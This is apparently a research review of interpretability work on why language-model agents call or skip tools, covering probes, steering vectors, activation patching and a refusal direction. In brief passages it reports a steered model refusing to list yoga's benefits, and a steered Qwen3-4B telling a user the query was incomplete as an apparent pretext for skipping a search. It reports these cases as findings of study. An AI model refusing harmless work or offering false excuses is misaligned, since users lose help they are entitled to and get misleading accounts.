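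Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, explain why a model might represent emotions. A model first learns to predict text that people wrote, and a frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one, so it helps to represent which kind of customer is writing. Developers then train the model to play an assistant. They can't specify what the assistant should do in every situation, so the model fills the gaps with what it learned about people. The emotion representations the team found in Claude Sonnet 4.5 do affect its behaviour. Human words for emotions are therefore a sensible source of hypotheses. If an agent has failed six times with a tool, "frustrated" may well describe a state the model has, and the word suggests which representation to look for.

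The guess still needs testing, because a model can have a concept of a state without being in that state. Sofroniew and colleagues presume that models also learn representations of hunger and fatigue, yet nobody concludes that a model is hungry because it understands a story about a hungry child. They also found that the emotion representations reflect whichever emotion is relevant to the current text, which may be the user's, and do not by themselves track any one character's state. An agent reading an angry bug report about a search tool could therefore have representations of anger and the search tool active together without being angry at the tool.

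### Probes that find what the model doesn't use

Suppose a researcher trains a probe to predict, from the activations at the end of the prompt, whether the agent will skip the search tool, and the probe is right 95% of the time. Some of that accuracy may come from the probe itself, because a sufficiently flexible probe can memorise which words go with which answers even if the model's activations are not organised around those answers.

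Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for whether a probe could be succeeding by memorising words. They trained probes to read parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then trained the same kinds of probe on random labels, with each word keeping its label in every sentence. Because these labels have no connection to grammar, a probe can learn them only by memorising words. A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, while a more flexible probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%. More of the flexible probe's accuracy on parts of speech could therefore come from memorisation. The equivalent test for tools is to give each tool name a random label and see whether the probe learns those labels almost as easily as it learns avoidance.

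Control labels can also test whether a probe relies on a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a state copied from a model's written-out reasoning will help it answer directly. States from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat their shuffled versions, so they had detected more than position. Similarly, an agent may skip searches more often late in a session, so a "reluctance" probe that failed this control might be measuring only how long the session had lasted.

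Passing such controls shows that the information is in the activations, but only an intervention can settle whether the model uses it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) separates the claim that a representation forms from the claim that later computation draws on it. The first can be true without the second. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) cites work by Konrad and colleagues on a model whose activations clearly encode the moral framing of a prompt, although the framing has no measurable effect on the model's verdicts.

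Both the probe and the intervention may also succeed when the direction they use has been given the wrong label. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, argue that directions named after concepts such as "correct" or "safe" often track how probable the model already finds an answer. Probes trained on pairs in which the correct answer was also the more probable one were better at picking correct answers than a simple baseline that used the model's own probabilities, but probes trained on pairs in which the wrong answer was more probable did worse than the baseline. In Gemma-3-4B, a steering vector built to favour correct answers likewise favoured whichever answer the model had initially found more probable.

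A "dislike" vector built by comparing skipped calls with completed ones may encode only that a call is unlikely. A task that requires the neglected tool can distinguish dislike from low probability, because a real dislike signal should stay high even when the agent is nearly certain to call the tool.

### States the model never enters by itself

Steering can show that a vector changes behaviour, but the changed behaviour may come from a state that the model never reaches on its own. Similarly, making a person's arm jerk with an electric current doesn't explain how that person usually waves.

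In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove a strong version of this worry. Prompts consist of discrete tokens, so the activations they can produce are isolated points in a continuous space. Adding a steering vector almost surely moves the activations to a point that no prompt produces. The theorem only concerns exact matches, so it applies even to a steering vector too small to matter. They also searched three models for prompts that came close to the steered states and found none, but no search can cover every prompt.

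It matters more whether the departure from natural states does harm. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily departures arise even when a researcher uses only natural values. Suppose that all of a model's normal states lie within a circle of radius 1, with (1, 0) and (0, 1) on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the circle. Grant and colleagues call such a departure harmless if it does not affect the later layers. They call it pernicious if it activates pathways that are inactive in ordinary runs, because the expected behaviour can then appear for a reason unrelated to how the model normally works.

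Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, found that measuring how far an altered state lies from natural ones is a poor way to detect interventions that succeed through the wrong mechanism. In four models, they planted hidden pathways that were inactive on every test prompt, so that they would know exactly which interventions had succeeded through them. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 at identifying these false successes, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If anything, the false successes lay closer to natural states than the real ones did.

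A test further along in the network worked better. Liu and Chen kept the later neurons within the range they show in natural runs with the same output, and measured how much of the effect disappeared. The test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons out of their usual range. It was unreliable when every neuron stayed within range and only the combination was unusual, and there is no dependable test for that case yet.

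The problem may be uncommon in practice. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their natural range. However, the share was about 30% in a search of Qwen2.5-7B that deliberately excluded the most obvious directions.

In a tool experiment, the researcher should check that adding random vectors of the same size as the steering vector doesn't change tool use. The steering strength should also stay within the range that ordinary conversations produce. If some prompts naturally put the model in the supposed state of reluctance, the agent should skip the tool on those prompts without any steering, and removing the state should restore the calls.

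### Patching that creates its own effect

Activation patching seems safer because it uses values the model actually computed, but copying only part of a state can still mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) demonstrated this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with a network small enough to check by hand.

The network has one input $x$, three hidden units and one output:

$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x.$$

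The signal travels through $h_3$. The unit $h_1$ also holds the input but does not affect the output, while $h_2$ would affect the output but is always zero. Patching $h_3$ from a run on 5 into a run on 1 changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should. Patching $h_1$ alone or $h_2$ alone does not change the output.

But suppose the researcher copies along the direction that mixes $h_1$ and $h_2$ equally. The hidden state becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$. The patch works perfectly without changing the unit that carries the signal. It uses variation in a unit that has no effect on the output to activate a unit that is normally dormant.

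Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. They gave the model sentences that named two people, such as Mary and John, and ended just as John was giving something to someone. The correct next word was "Mary", the name that had not been repeated. They searched one feed-forward layer for a single direction that encoded the order of the names. Patching along that direction cut the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while patching the entire layer increased it by 8%.

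They then removed the part of the direction that the rest of the network cannot read. A genuine effect should survive this, but this one fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. The effect of a direction they found in the residual stream did survive the same test, falling only from 140.7% to 127.5%. Anything over 100% means that the model on average came to prefer the wrong name.

Comparing the effect of a learned direction with that of the whole state at the same place is a generally useful check, because the state contains the direction. Tanyel and Ayvaz show that the effects of a state's perpendicular parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole state. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. In one of their examples, Qwen2.5-0.5B judged a film review, and patching one learned direction moved its answer three times as far as replacing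 the review. Most of this excess came from the training objective, which rewarded finding a direction with as large an effect as possible, and changing only the objective removed it.

The whole-state comparison wouldn't catch the illusion in the three-unit network, because the misleading patch and the complete one both give 5. Removing the unread part would reveal it, because copying $h_2$ alone does nothing. A careful study of tool avoidance should therefore run both checks.

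Not everyone agrees that such effects are illusions. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, Wu and colleagues think they may reveal causal structure that is latent in the network. That could be true, and it would matter for understanding what the model can be made to do. But it doesn't help explain why an agent skipped its search tool on a run when the latent pathway was inactive.

### A ladder of claims

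With these controls in place, claims about an avoided tool can be arranged by how much they assert.

| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Stable behaviour: the agent reliably avoids the tool | Repeated runs fall below a baseline when the order, wording and history vary |
| Decodable state: the activations carry information specific to the avoidance | A probe works on new tasks and tool names, and beats probes trained on control labels |
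| Causally used state: the model draws on that information when it chooses | Removing or patching the state changes the choice as predicted; random directions don't, and the effect survives the patching checks |
| Evaluative state: the information concerns how favourable the tool is to the model | The state follows changes in the model's preferences, and "broken", "unnecessary" and "forbidden" don't explain it |
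| Felt experience: being averse to the tool feels like something to the agent | Nothing above is sufficient |

Most everyday complaints about agents meet the standard in the top row at best, and many don't meet it because nobody counted how often the behavior occurred. Showing that a state is decodable requires access to the activations, which outsiders lack for closed models such as Claude and Gemini. Showing that the state affects behavior requires changing the activations as well as reading them.

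Showing that a state is evaluative requires experiments that separate "bad option" from every descriptive property that usually comes with it, which existing tools can do. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) attempt this for choices between tasks. They check whether a state predicts preferences, whether it shifts when those preferences shift, and whether steering it changes choices.

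None of this implies felt experience. Every other row describes what a state carries information about and what it does, and an evaluative state could in principle do both without anyone feeling anything. There is some evidence that this happens in people. Piotr Winkielman, Kent Berridge and Julia Wilbarger reported in 2005 that thirsty volunteers shown smiling faces, too briefly to notice them, poured and drank more than volunteers shown angry ones. Their reported mood did not change, so the smiling faces had apparently made the drink more attractive without causing a feeling the volunteers could report. Sofroniew and colleagues also stress that the emotion representations in Claude do not imply subjective experience.

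Some philosophers hold that having an experience is nothing more than having the right functional organisation. On that view, evidence about mechanisms could in principle bear on the last row. But their theories require more than a low valuation that affects a choice. Global workspace theory, for instance, ties consciousness to information that becomes available to many different processes at once. To argue that an agent feels averse to its search tool, someone would have to defend such a theory and show that the agent meets its conditions.

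## The internal state that decides whether to call a tool

In October 2026, Gong and colleagues located a state in Qwen3-8B that controls whether the model opens a tool call, and traced part of the computation that sets that state. They found that a model can be ready to make a call and then hold it back because of how the user phrased the request.

### Two prompts that differ in one word

Any part of a long prompt could affect whether an agent calls a tool, so Gong and colleagues changed only the verb of the request. In one example, they give the model a tool for writing files and ask it to "Save the function body in solve.py". The function should check whether a typed name could result from holding some keys down too long. The paired prompt replaces "Save" with "Explore" and is otherwise identical.

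In each pair, the action prompt uses *add*, *build*, *complete*, *save* or *write*, and the analysis prompt uses *discuss*, *explore*, *inspect*, *review* or *study*. The team assembled 500 pairs from programming tasks in Python, Java and C++, and used 300 to find the state and 200 to test it. They selected pairs in which the model started a tool call on the action prompt and answered in text on the analysis prompt. This selection makes the contrast clear but also inflates the results on these pairs, so the tests on other kinds of request are stronger evidence.

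### Finding the tool-call vector

The researchers first used activation patching. At each layer, they copied the residual stream from an action prompt into the matching analysis prompt, either at the verb or at the last position, where the model predicts its first token. Patching the verb restored the tool call in early layers, and patching the last position restored it in later layers. At layer 24 of 36, patching the last position restored the call on every held-out analysis prompt.

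They then averaged the difference between the paired states. If $h(x_i^{\text{act}})$ and $h(x_i^{\text{an}})$ are the layer-24 activations at the last position for the action and analysis prompts of pair $i$, the tool-call vector is

$$\mu_\Delta = \frac{1}{300}\sum_{i=1}^{300}\left[h(x_i^{\text{act}}) - h(x_i^{\text{an}})\right].$$

Adding $\mu_\Delta$ to the analysis prompts should induce calls if the vector is sufficient, and subtracting it from the action prompts should prevent them if it is necessary. Gong and colleagues measured both effects on the logit of the marker that opens a call, which is the model's raw score for that token before conversion to a probability. Writing $\bar z$ for the average logit,

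$$\text{Suff} = \frac{\bar z_{\text{an}+\mu} - \bar z_{\text{an}}}{\bar z_{\text{act}} - \bar z_{\text{an}}}, \qquad \text{Nec} = \frac{\bar z_{\text{act}} - \bar z_{\text{act}-\mu}}{\bar z_{\text{act}} - \bar z_{\text{an}}}.$$

A score of 1 means that the vector moves the logit by as much as changing the verb does. The average logit was 32.28 on action prompts and 25.11 on analysis prompts, a gap of 7.17. Adding the vector on analysis prompts raised the logit by 7.39, a sufficiency score of 1.03, and raised the call rate from 0% to 100%. Subtracting it on action prompts lowered the logit by 7.48, a necessity score of 1.04, and lowered the call rate from 100% to 0%.

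A random vector of the same length had a much smaller effect. In a separate check on 300 pairs, it induced calls on 18.7% of analysis prompts and prevented them on 2.3% of action prompts. The 18.7% rate is not negligible and suggests that some analysis prompts are close enough to the decision boundary for an arbitrary vector to trigger a call.

Steering can also work through pathways that are dormant in ordinary runs, as Liu and Chen showed with planted examples. One measurement by Gong and colleagues is evidence against this here. They identified three attention heads in later layers that support the call marker on action prompts. When they added the vector to analysis prompts, all three heads contributed almost as much as they do on real action prompts. The strongest added 24.43 to the marker's logit, compared with 24.58 on a real action prompt and 11.13 on an unaltered analysis prompt.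 At least in these heads, the steered model behaves as if it had read "write".

A linear probe could distinguish action prompts from analysis prompts at layer 1, but it is very unlikely to be detecting a decision there, because the gap along the tool-call vector stays near zero for the first fifteen layers and mostly forms in layers 20 to 23.

### Other tools, long conversations and requests without the verb

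Gong and colleagues tested whether the vector encoded more than the difference between *write* and *discuss*, since otherwise it would be of little use for explaining why agents skip a search. They applied the vector from the coding prompts to web search, SQL database queries and sending email, with new verbs such as *retrieve* and *dispatch*. They kept its direction and rescaled its length for each task. On 100 pairs per tool, adding the vector always induced a call and subtracting it always prevented one, while a random vector of equal length changed no decisions.

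A harder test used τ²-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations. The contexts ran from 5,385 to 15,690 tokens and included 16 to 43 available tools and a history of earlier calls. Subtracting the vector at its original length suppressed 36.7% of the calls Qwen3-8B would have made, and adding it induced calls on 70.0% of the turns where the model would have answered in text. With the random vector, the rates were 1.5% and 0.0%. The vector clearly affects tool calls in realistic conversations, but the model still made nearly two thirds of its calls when the vector was subtracted, so something else in a long conversation can keep the model calling tools.

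The last test used requests with no instruction to act, such as questions beginning "Is it true that". Subtracting the vector prevented 93.1% of the 160 calls that Qwen3-8B would otherwise have made. Subtracting it at 1.5 times its original length prevented all of them, compared with 16.2% for a random vector.

Gong and colleagues do not report confidence intervals for these main results. If the 199 calls in the τ²-Bench test were independent, the Wilson interval around 36.7% would run from 30% to 44%. Several decision points may come from the same conversation, which would make the true uncertainty larger.

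### A tendency to call, and what holds it back

Gong and colleagues argue that the scaffold creates a strong tendency to call the tool whenever the prompt contains a task. Action verbs such as "write" have little effect on this tendency, while analysis verbs such as "discuss" suppress it. This is nearly the opposite of the natural guess that "write" creates the tendency and "discuss" has no effect.

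To find where the tendency comes from, they removed parts of the scaffold and measured the probability that the model's first token begins a tool call. The neutral requests used verbs such as *consider*, *handle* and *process*.

| Scaffold | Neutral request | Analysis request |
|---|---|---|
| Complete (role instructions, tool description, format template) | 84.9% | 0.4% |
| Without the format template | below 0.0001% | below 0.0001% |
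| Without the tool description | 95.2% | 41.1% |
| Tool description replaced by neutral text of equal length | 73.1% | 15.5% |
| Format template only | 100.0% | 99.5% |

The format template is enough to make Qwen3-8B open a tool call, even when the user asks it to discuss something and the prompt describes no tool. Adding the tool description makes the model more selective. Here, the description gives the model grounds for not calling the tool as well as for calling it.

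The model opened a tool call only when it had both a task and the scaffold. It never opened one in reply to an empty message, a greeting or an unrelated question, even with the full scaffold in place, and action requests produced no calls without a scaffold.

Whether these call rates show "discuss" suppressing tool calls or "write" promoting them depends on the baseline. On a set of 300 tasks, the model called the tool 86.7% of the time with neutral verbs, 100% with action verbs and 0% with analysis verbs. With neutral verbs as the baseline, this looks like suppression. When the prompt contained only the body of the task, with no verb, the model called the tool 32.3% of the time. Against that baseline, action verbs raise the rate by 68 points and analysis verbs lower it by 32.

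Better evidence comes from inside the network. Gong and colleagues used transcoders, which approximate each feed-forward block as a sum of many simple features. Every feature has an activation, which depends on the prompt, and a fixed output vector $w_f$ that it adds to the residual stream in proportion. A feature's contribution to the gap between action and analysis prompts is

$$\kappa_f = (\bar a_f^{\text{act}} - \bar a_f^{\text{an}})\,\langle w_f, \hat\mu_\Delta\rangle,$$

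where $\bar a_f$ is its average activation on each kind of prompt and the last term measures how far its output points along the tool-call vector. A feature can widen the gap by pushing towards a call on action prompts or by pushing away from one on analysis prompts. Suppose a feature has activation 3 on analysis prompts and 0 on action prompts, and its output points away from calling with strength −2. Its contribution is (0 − 3) × (−2) = 6, all of it from suppression.

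Across layers 20 to 23, features more active on analysis prompts contributed about twice as much as features more active on action prompts. In layer 23, where most of the gap forms, they contributed 4.18 times as much. One prominent layer-23 feature promotes words like "nowhere", "none", "neither" and "nothing", and the training prompts that activate it most contain *discuss* and *explore*.

Silencing the five strongest suppressing features, out of 655,360 in those layers, raised the rate of tool calls on analysis prompts from 3.0% to 25.5%, with the requests unchanged. Silencing randomly chosen suppressing features from the same layers instead gave a rate of 2.5%. So on some of these prompts, the model answered in text because a few features suppressed a tool call. Not calling a tool can therefore result from a specific computation.

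Five features account for only part of the effect, since about three quarters of the analysis prompts still produced no call. In a broader intervention, the researchers gave analysis prompts the feed-forward outputs of layers 20 to 23 from their action twins, and calls rose from 3% to 95%. Resetting only the position along the tool-call vector then brought calls down to zero. In the reverse exchange, action prompts that received the analysis outputs still opened a call 93% of the time. The suppressing outputs are thus needed to stop a call on a "discuss" prompt but are rarely enough to stop one on a "write" prompt, so suppression in these blocks can't be the whole explanation.

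### Seven models, unevenly

Gong and colleagues repeated the work on seven models, using a separate vector for each. The last column gives the contribution of features more active on analysis prompts divided by the contribution of features more active on action prompts.

| Model | New tools: decisions changed | τ²-Bench: calls suppressed | τ²-Bench: calls induced | No cue verb: calls suppressed | Suppression ratio |
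|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 87.7% | 61.3% | 83.0% | 100.0% | 3.26 |
| Qwen3-8B | 100.0% | 36.7% | 70.0% | 93.1% | 1.99 |
| Qwen3-14B | 100.0% | 97.0% | 73.0% | 100.0% | 2.41 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 91.1% | 88.4% | 7.5% | 100.0% | 1.58 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100.0% | 91.3% | 69.0% | 100.0% | 1.30 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 100.0% | 75.0% | 92.0% | 100.0% | 1.61 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 43.0% | 95.5% | 45.0% | 35.5% | 2.11 |

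The suppression ratio exceeds 1 in every model, so the asymmetry isn't specific to Qwen3-8B. How well the vector controls behaviour varies much more between models. Control is weakest in Granite, an IBM model, where the vector changed fewer than half of the decisions about new tools and suppressed 35.5% of calls on requests without a cue verb. Lengthening the vector by half raised that figure to 88.5%, compared with 27.5% for a random vector, which suggests that Granite uses a similar direction but needs a stronger intervention. In Qwen3.5-4B, the vector reliably stops calls in τ²-Bench but hardly ever starts one.

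The perfect scores in the column for requests without a cue verb should be discounted somewhat, because a random vector at one and a half times the original length also suppressed 44.7% of those calls in Qwen3-14B and 73.8% in Qwen3.5-9B. Calls on such requests seem fragile in some models, where almost any disturbance of the right size can prevent them.

### Turning the call rate up and down

The tool-call vector comes from a contrast in wording, so it helps that a second study found a similar direction without altering the wording of its questions. In *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (August 2026) offered five models a search tool, a calculator and a Python tool, under a prompt that allowed tools without requiring them. They ranked a few thousand ordinary questions by how likely the model was to open a call, then subtracted the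 average activations of the bottom 10% from those of the top 10%.

Without steering, the five models called tools at very different rates. Qwen3-4B called one on 7% of questions, and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model did so on 83%. Subtracting twice the vector lowered the rate to 0% in every model, and adding twice the vector raised it to 100% in four models and to 82% in Qwen3-4B. Very strong steering also damaged the calls. For example, Gemma-4-E4B and gpt-oss-20b began to name tools that did not exist.

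The vector generalized fairly well to other tools. Chen and colleagues applied it to six tools it had not been fitted on, including translation, weather and email. For five of them, it suppressed calls more strongly than a vector built from that tool's own requests. It had little effect on which tool Qwen3-4B chose. Under steering, 99% of the model's calls on arithmetic problems still went to the calculator.

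They then asked whether a model's position along the vector determines the decision or merely contributes to it. Their test, projection clamping, sets that position to the same value $c$ for every question and leaves the rest of the activation $h$ alone:

$$h' = h + (c - h\cdot\hat v)\,\hat v,$$

where $\hat v$ is the vector scaled to length 1. They chose the values of $c$ by reference to the positions that ordinary questions produce.

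| Position along the vector | Qwen3-4B call rate | Gemma-4-E4B call rate |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 5% | 37% |
| 2 standard deviations below average | 1% | 1% |
| Average | 3% | 61% |
| 2 standard deviations above average | 11% | 100% |
| 3 standard deviations above average | 16% | 100% |

In Gemma, the position almost completely determines whether the model calls a tool. In Qwen3-4B it has a real but small effect, and clamping never comes near the 82% that ordinary steering achieved. Chen and colleagues suggest that the decision depends on how the position combines with other information about the question, and that clamping erases the natural differences between questions. The additive push may also be larger. At twice the gap between the most and least call-prone questions, it could move Qwen3-4B well past three standard deviations, into states that ordinary questions seldom produce.

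Removing the component, which sets the position to zero, raised Gemma's call rate from 37% to 90%. It also made the calls nearly indiscriminate. Gemma normally searched for 95% of questions about obscure subjects and 69% of questions about famous ones, where skipping the search made the most sense. After the removal, it searched for 99% and 97%.

### Models that reason before they act

Both studies read the decision at the model's first token, with written reasoning switched off or bypassed in models that had it. Many agents, however, reason in writing before they act. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) probed two such models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, just before the first word of reasoning. On two benchmarks of when to call a tool, the probes predicted the eventual decision with an AUC above 0.90. AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random case with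 a tool call above a random case without one, so 0.5 is guessing.

At the strongest settings, steering along the matching direction suppressed 11% to 58% of calls, depending on the model and benchmark, and induced calls in 21% to 79% of cases where the model would have made none. Steering with a vector from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions. However, the strongest settings used 12 to 30 times the natural difference between the two groups, whereas Gong and colleagues mostly used the natural difference itself, so these results are weaker evidence about ordinary decisions.

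When experimenters steered Qwen3-4B by subtracting a vector, it skipped a tool call in a way that looked much like reluctance. A user had asked for a unisex hair salon in Pleasanton, and without steering the model normally called the right tool after five sentences of reasoning. With steering, it wrote nearly three times as much, including reasoning about whether the city needed a state after it, and finally told the user that the query was incomplete. The subtraction caused the model to skip the call, and the doubt about the city's format came afterwards, though someone reading the transcript would take that doubt as an excuse not to search.

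### Could the avoidance be a refusal?

Refusal is the best-studied case of a model holding back. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) compared activations on harmful and harmless instructions in 13 chat models and found one direction in each that controlled whether the model refused. Adding this direction to a Gemma model's activations made it decline to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. Gong and colleagues note that a refusal signal overrides a chat model's inclination to comply with a request, much as an analysis verb overrides the inclination to call a tool in their own result.

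Later work found that refusal involves more than one direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of non-compliance, such as safety refusals, requests beyond the model's abilities and requests with missing information. Most pairs had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, and a few were close to 0. Safety refusals clustered apart from the cases of missing ability or information. Yet steering along any of the directions had much the same effect of making the model refuse more requests of every kind. Research on the tool-call vector is now roughly where research on the refusal direction was in 2024, and this vector may also turn out to reflect several distinct representations that respond to the same steering.

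Steering is therefore a poor way to find out whether an agent that skips a tool is refusing. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this for tool calls. In five models, the strength of the refusal signal at the moment of decision helped predict whether the model would make an unsafe call (AUC 0.76 to 0.86). When raising the signal stopped a call, the model usually made no call at all instead of a safer one, so a refusal state can look exactly like avoidance of tools. Strong steering also suppressed harmless tool use or degraded the output.

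Suppose an agent keeps skipping its email tool. An investigator can start by testing how it behaves with different emails, because a refusal should depend on what the email would do. If the agent skips a reminder to the user's own address as often as a message to a thousand strangers, it probably isn't refusing. If it sends the reminder, but sends the message to the thousand people only after the user explains that they are subscribers, refusal is more plausible.

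The next step is to read the activations without changing them. The investigator collects prompts on which the agent openly declines, sorts them by reason (policy, missing ability, missing information), and computes a direction for each reason by comparing their activations with those from prompts the agent completes. These prompts should include the tools, because Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, found that the neurons a model uses to recognize harm partly differ between conversation and tool use. If the skipped emails score high on the policy direction, the agent is probably refusing, but if they score high on missing information, it may only need an address. The investigator also needs a comparison group of runs in which the agent skipped the tool for a known and innocent reason, such as having already sent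 the message, since all skipped calls might share some activity merely because no call follows.

### Suppression without dislike

The experiments provide good evidence that the tool-call vector is a causally used state in Qwen3-8B. They don't show that it is an evaluative state, the next claim on the ladder. The vector comes from contrasting requests to do something with requests to talk about it. A model that answers "discuss this function" in prose is doing what the user asked, so the absence of a tool call needn't reflect reluctance.

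Gong and colleagues describe the suppressing features as signals that a tool is unnecessary, based on the words these features promote and the prompts that activate them. Much of the same evidence would also fit a signal that the request calls for an answer in words. The signal may also differ from a judgement that the model can manage without a tool, since *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* found that the direction for calling a tool is almost at right angles to the direction for needing one at the point where the model selects its first token.

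The state also concerns tool calling in general. In Qwen3-8B, the same marker opens a call to any tool, so the tool-call vector alone can't explain why an agent readily calls its calculator and its database but never its search tool. The agent must also choose which tool to name, and *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) found a separate vector for each tool in that choice.

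The closest test for dislike is a small experiment in which Gong and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B requests beginning with *write* or *review*, along with either a tool for writing files or a tool for submitting reviews. The model called the file tool for 100% of "write" requests and 4% of "review" requests. It called the review tool for 100% of "review" requests and 34% of "write" requests. Whether it held back depended on how well the tool fit the request. If the model disliked the file tool, it should have sometimes avoided it even when asked to write a file, but it called the tool in all 100 such requests.

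## Whether the avoidance attaches to one particular tool

An agent that rarely searches may be slow to call any tool, or it may pass over the search tool in particular. The two are easy to confuse in a log. If the agent makes at most one call per question, the share of questions on which it searches is a product:

$$\Pr(\text{search}) = \Pr(\text{any call}) \times \Pr(\text{search} \mid \text{any call}).$$

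Suppose an agent calls a tool on 40% of questions and half of those calls are searches, so it searches on 20% of questions. If its search rate falls to 10%, the agent may have halved its calls to every tool, or it may still call a tool on 40% of questions but use search for only a quarter of those calls. The tool-call vector that Gong and colleagues found could explain the first change but not the second.

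The formula can still mislead when search is the only tool that fits the question. An agent that avoids search will then often make no call, which looks like a low general tendency to use tools. Researchers can distinguish the two by including questions that need other tools and checking whether the agent still calls those tools as usual.

In their August 2026 experiments, Chen and colleagues found a pattern that looks like avoidance of one tool. Some questions involved sorting words or working out dates, which suits a Python tool. Gemma-4-E4B and gpt-oss-20b rarely chose Python for these questions and used the search tool or the calculator for most of them. This continued when steering had raised the overall call rate to 100%, so a low general tendency to call tools can't be the cause. Qwen3-4B, steered in the same way, used Python for 90% of its calls on these questions. The team did not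 vary the Python tool's name, description or position, any of which might explain the pattern.

### Tools that exist only in the prompt

Words like "Paris" and "sadness" appear in millions of the sentences a model is trained on and leave lasting traces in its weights, but a tool that a developer wrote this morning has left none. In *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, a July paper by the same team, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) point out that this makes it uncertain whether a model has any stable representation of a tool.

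A lasting aversion would therefore have to attach to something familiar from training, such as the word "search", a type of task or a call format, and it would extend to every tool with that feature. An aversion to only one developer's tool would have to come from the prompt, so researchers would have to look for it in activations that change with the tool list.

*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* reports two tests of how far the model's state depends on a tool's name. In the first, the researchers replaced the names of 14 airline tools with anonymous tags, kept the descriptions, and trained a probe to predict which tool the model was about to call. They then gave every tool a different tag. The probe's accuracy changed by only a few percentage points in each of the five models, so it must have been using something other than the tag. In the second test,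 they shuffled ordinary names among the tools so that names no longer matched functions. In five of seven models, steering followed the new assignments rather than the names' usual meanings, so these models had evidently taken the pairing of name and function from the prompt.

### Switching a model from one tool to another

The main experiment in the same paper deals only with which tool the model names. Each prompt ends with the opening of a tool call, so the model's next words are a tool's name. The list contains 15 tools, including a translator, an alarm and a weather lookup. For each tool $t$, the researchers took two requests that needed it, recorded the residual stream at the last position of the prompt and averaged the results:

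$$\bar h_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} h_t^{(j)}.$$

They call this average the tool vector. To switch a request from tool $a$ to tool $b$, they added the difference between the two tool vectors at the same position:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,(\bar h_b - \bar h_a), \qquad \alpha = 0.7.$$

The subtraction cancels much of what the prompts have in common, such as the tool list and the format template.

Fifteen tools give 210 ordered pairs of an original tool and a target tool. When steered towards the target, eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters wrote its full name in 56% to 78% of pairs, compared with at most 1% without steering. The test requests had not been used to build the steering vectors. The steered models often filled in the inputs to suit the new tool. For example, when the researchers steered Llama-3.1-8B towards the stock-price tool on the request "Set alarm for 7am", it looked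 up an invented stock with the ticker ALRM.

Most of the failures occur because this steering acts only once, at the last layer, and so can change only the first token of a tool's name. Four of the tools have names beginning with "get", so a request for one of them can't be switched to another of the four, and a request for any other tool can be switched to only one of them. That leaves 11 × 14 + 11 = 165 pairs that the steering can switch, and it switched 161 to 163 of them in each of the three strongest models.

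An abstract of *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* for ICML, a machine-learning conference, reports switch rates of 93% to 100% for models of this size. It also attributes nearly all of the effect to a direction that raises the score of the first token in the tool's name. The latest version of the paper reports the lower rates because it counts only full tool names, and it limits the claim about the direction to the last layer.

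### Whether steering only raises the score of a name

Every token has an output direction, and the further the model's final state points along it, the higher that token's score. If steering towards the translator only pushed the state along the output direction for "translate", it would provide no evidence about how the model chooses a tool. The researchers therefore pushed the state by equal lengths along the steering direction and the target's output direction, at several layers, and compared the effects. They also removed the part of the steering direction that lay along the output directions of the 15 tools, then rescaled the remainder to the steering direction's original length.

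| Model and layer | Steering direction | Output direction | Steering direction without the output parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, middle | 92 | 2 | 91 |
| Gemma 3 4B, last | 119 | 136 | 1 |
| Qwen 3 4B, middle | 125 | 45 | 112 |
| Qwen 3 4B, last | 150 | 165 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, middle | 53 | 6 | 52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, last | 125 | 159 | 0 |

Each number is a count of switches out of 210. The last column comes from a separate run, in which the full steering direction produced counts within three switches of those shown.

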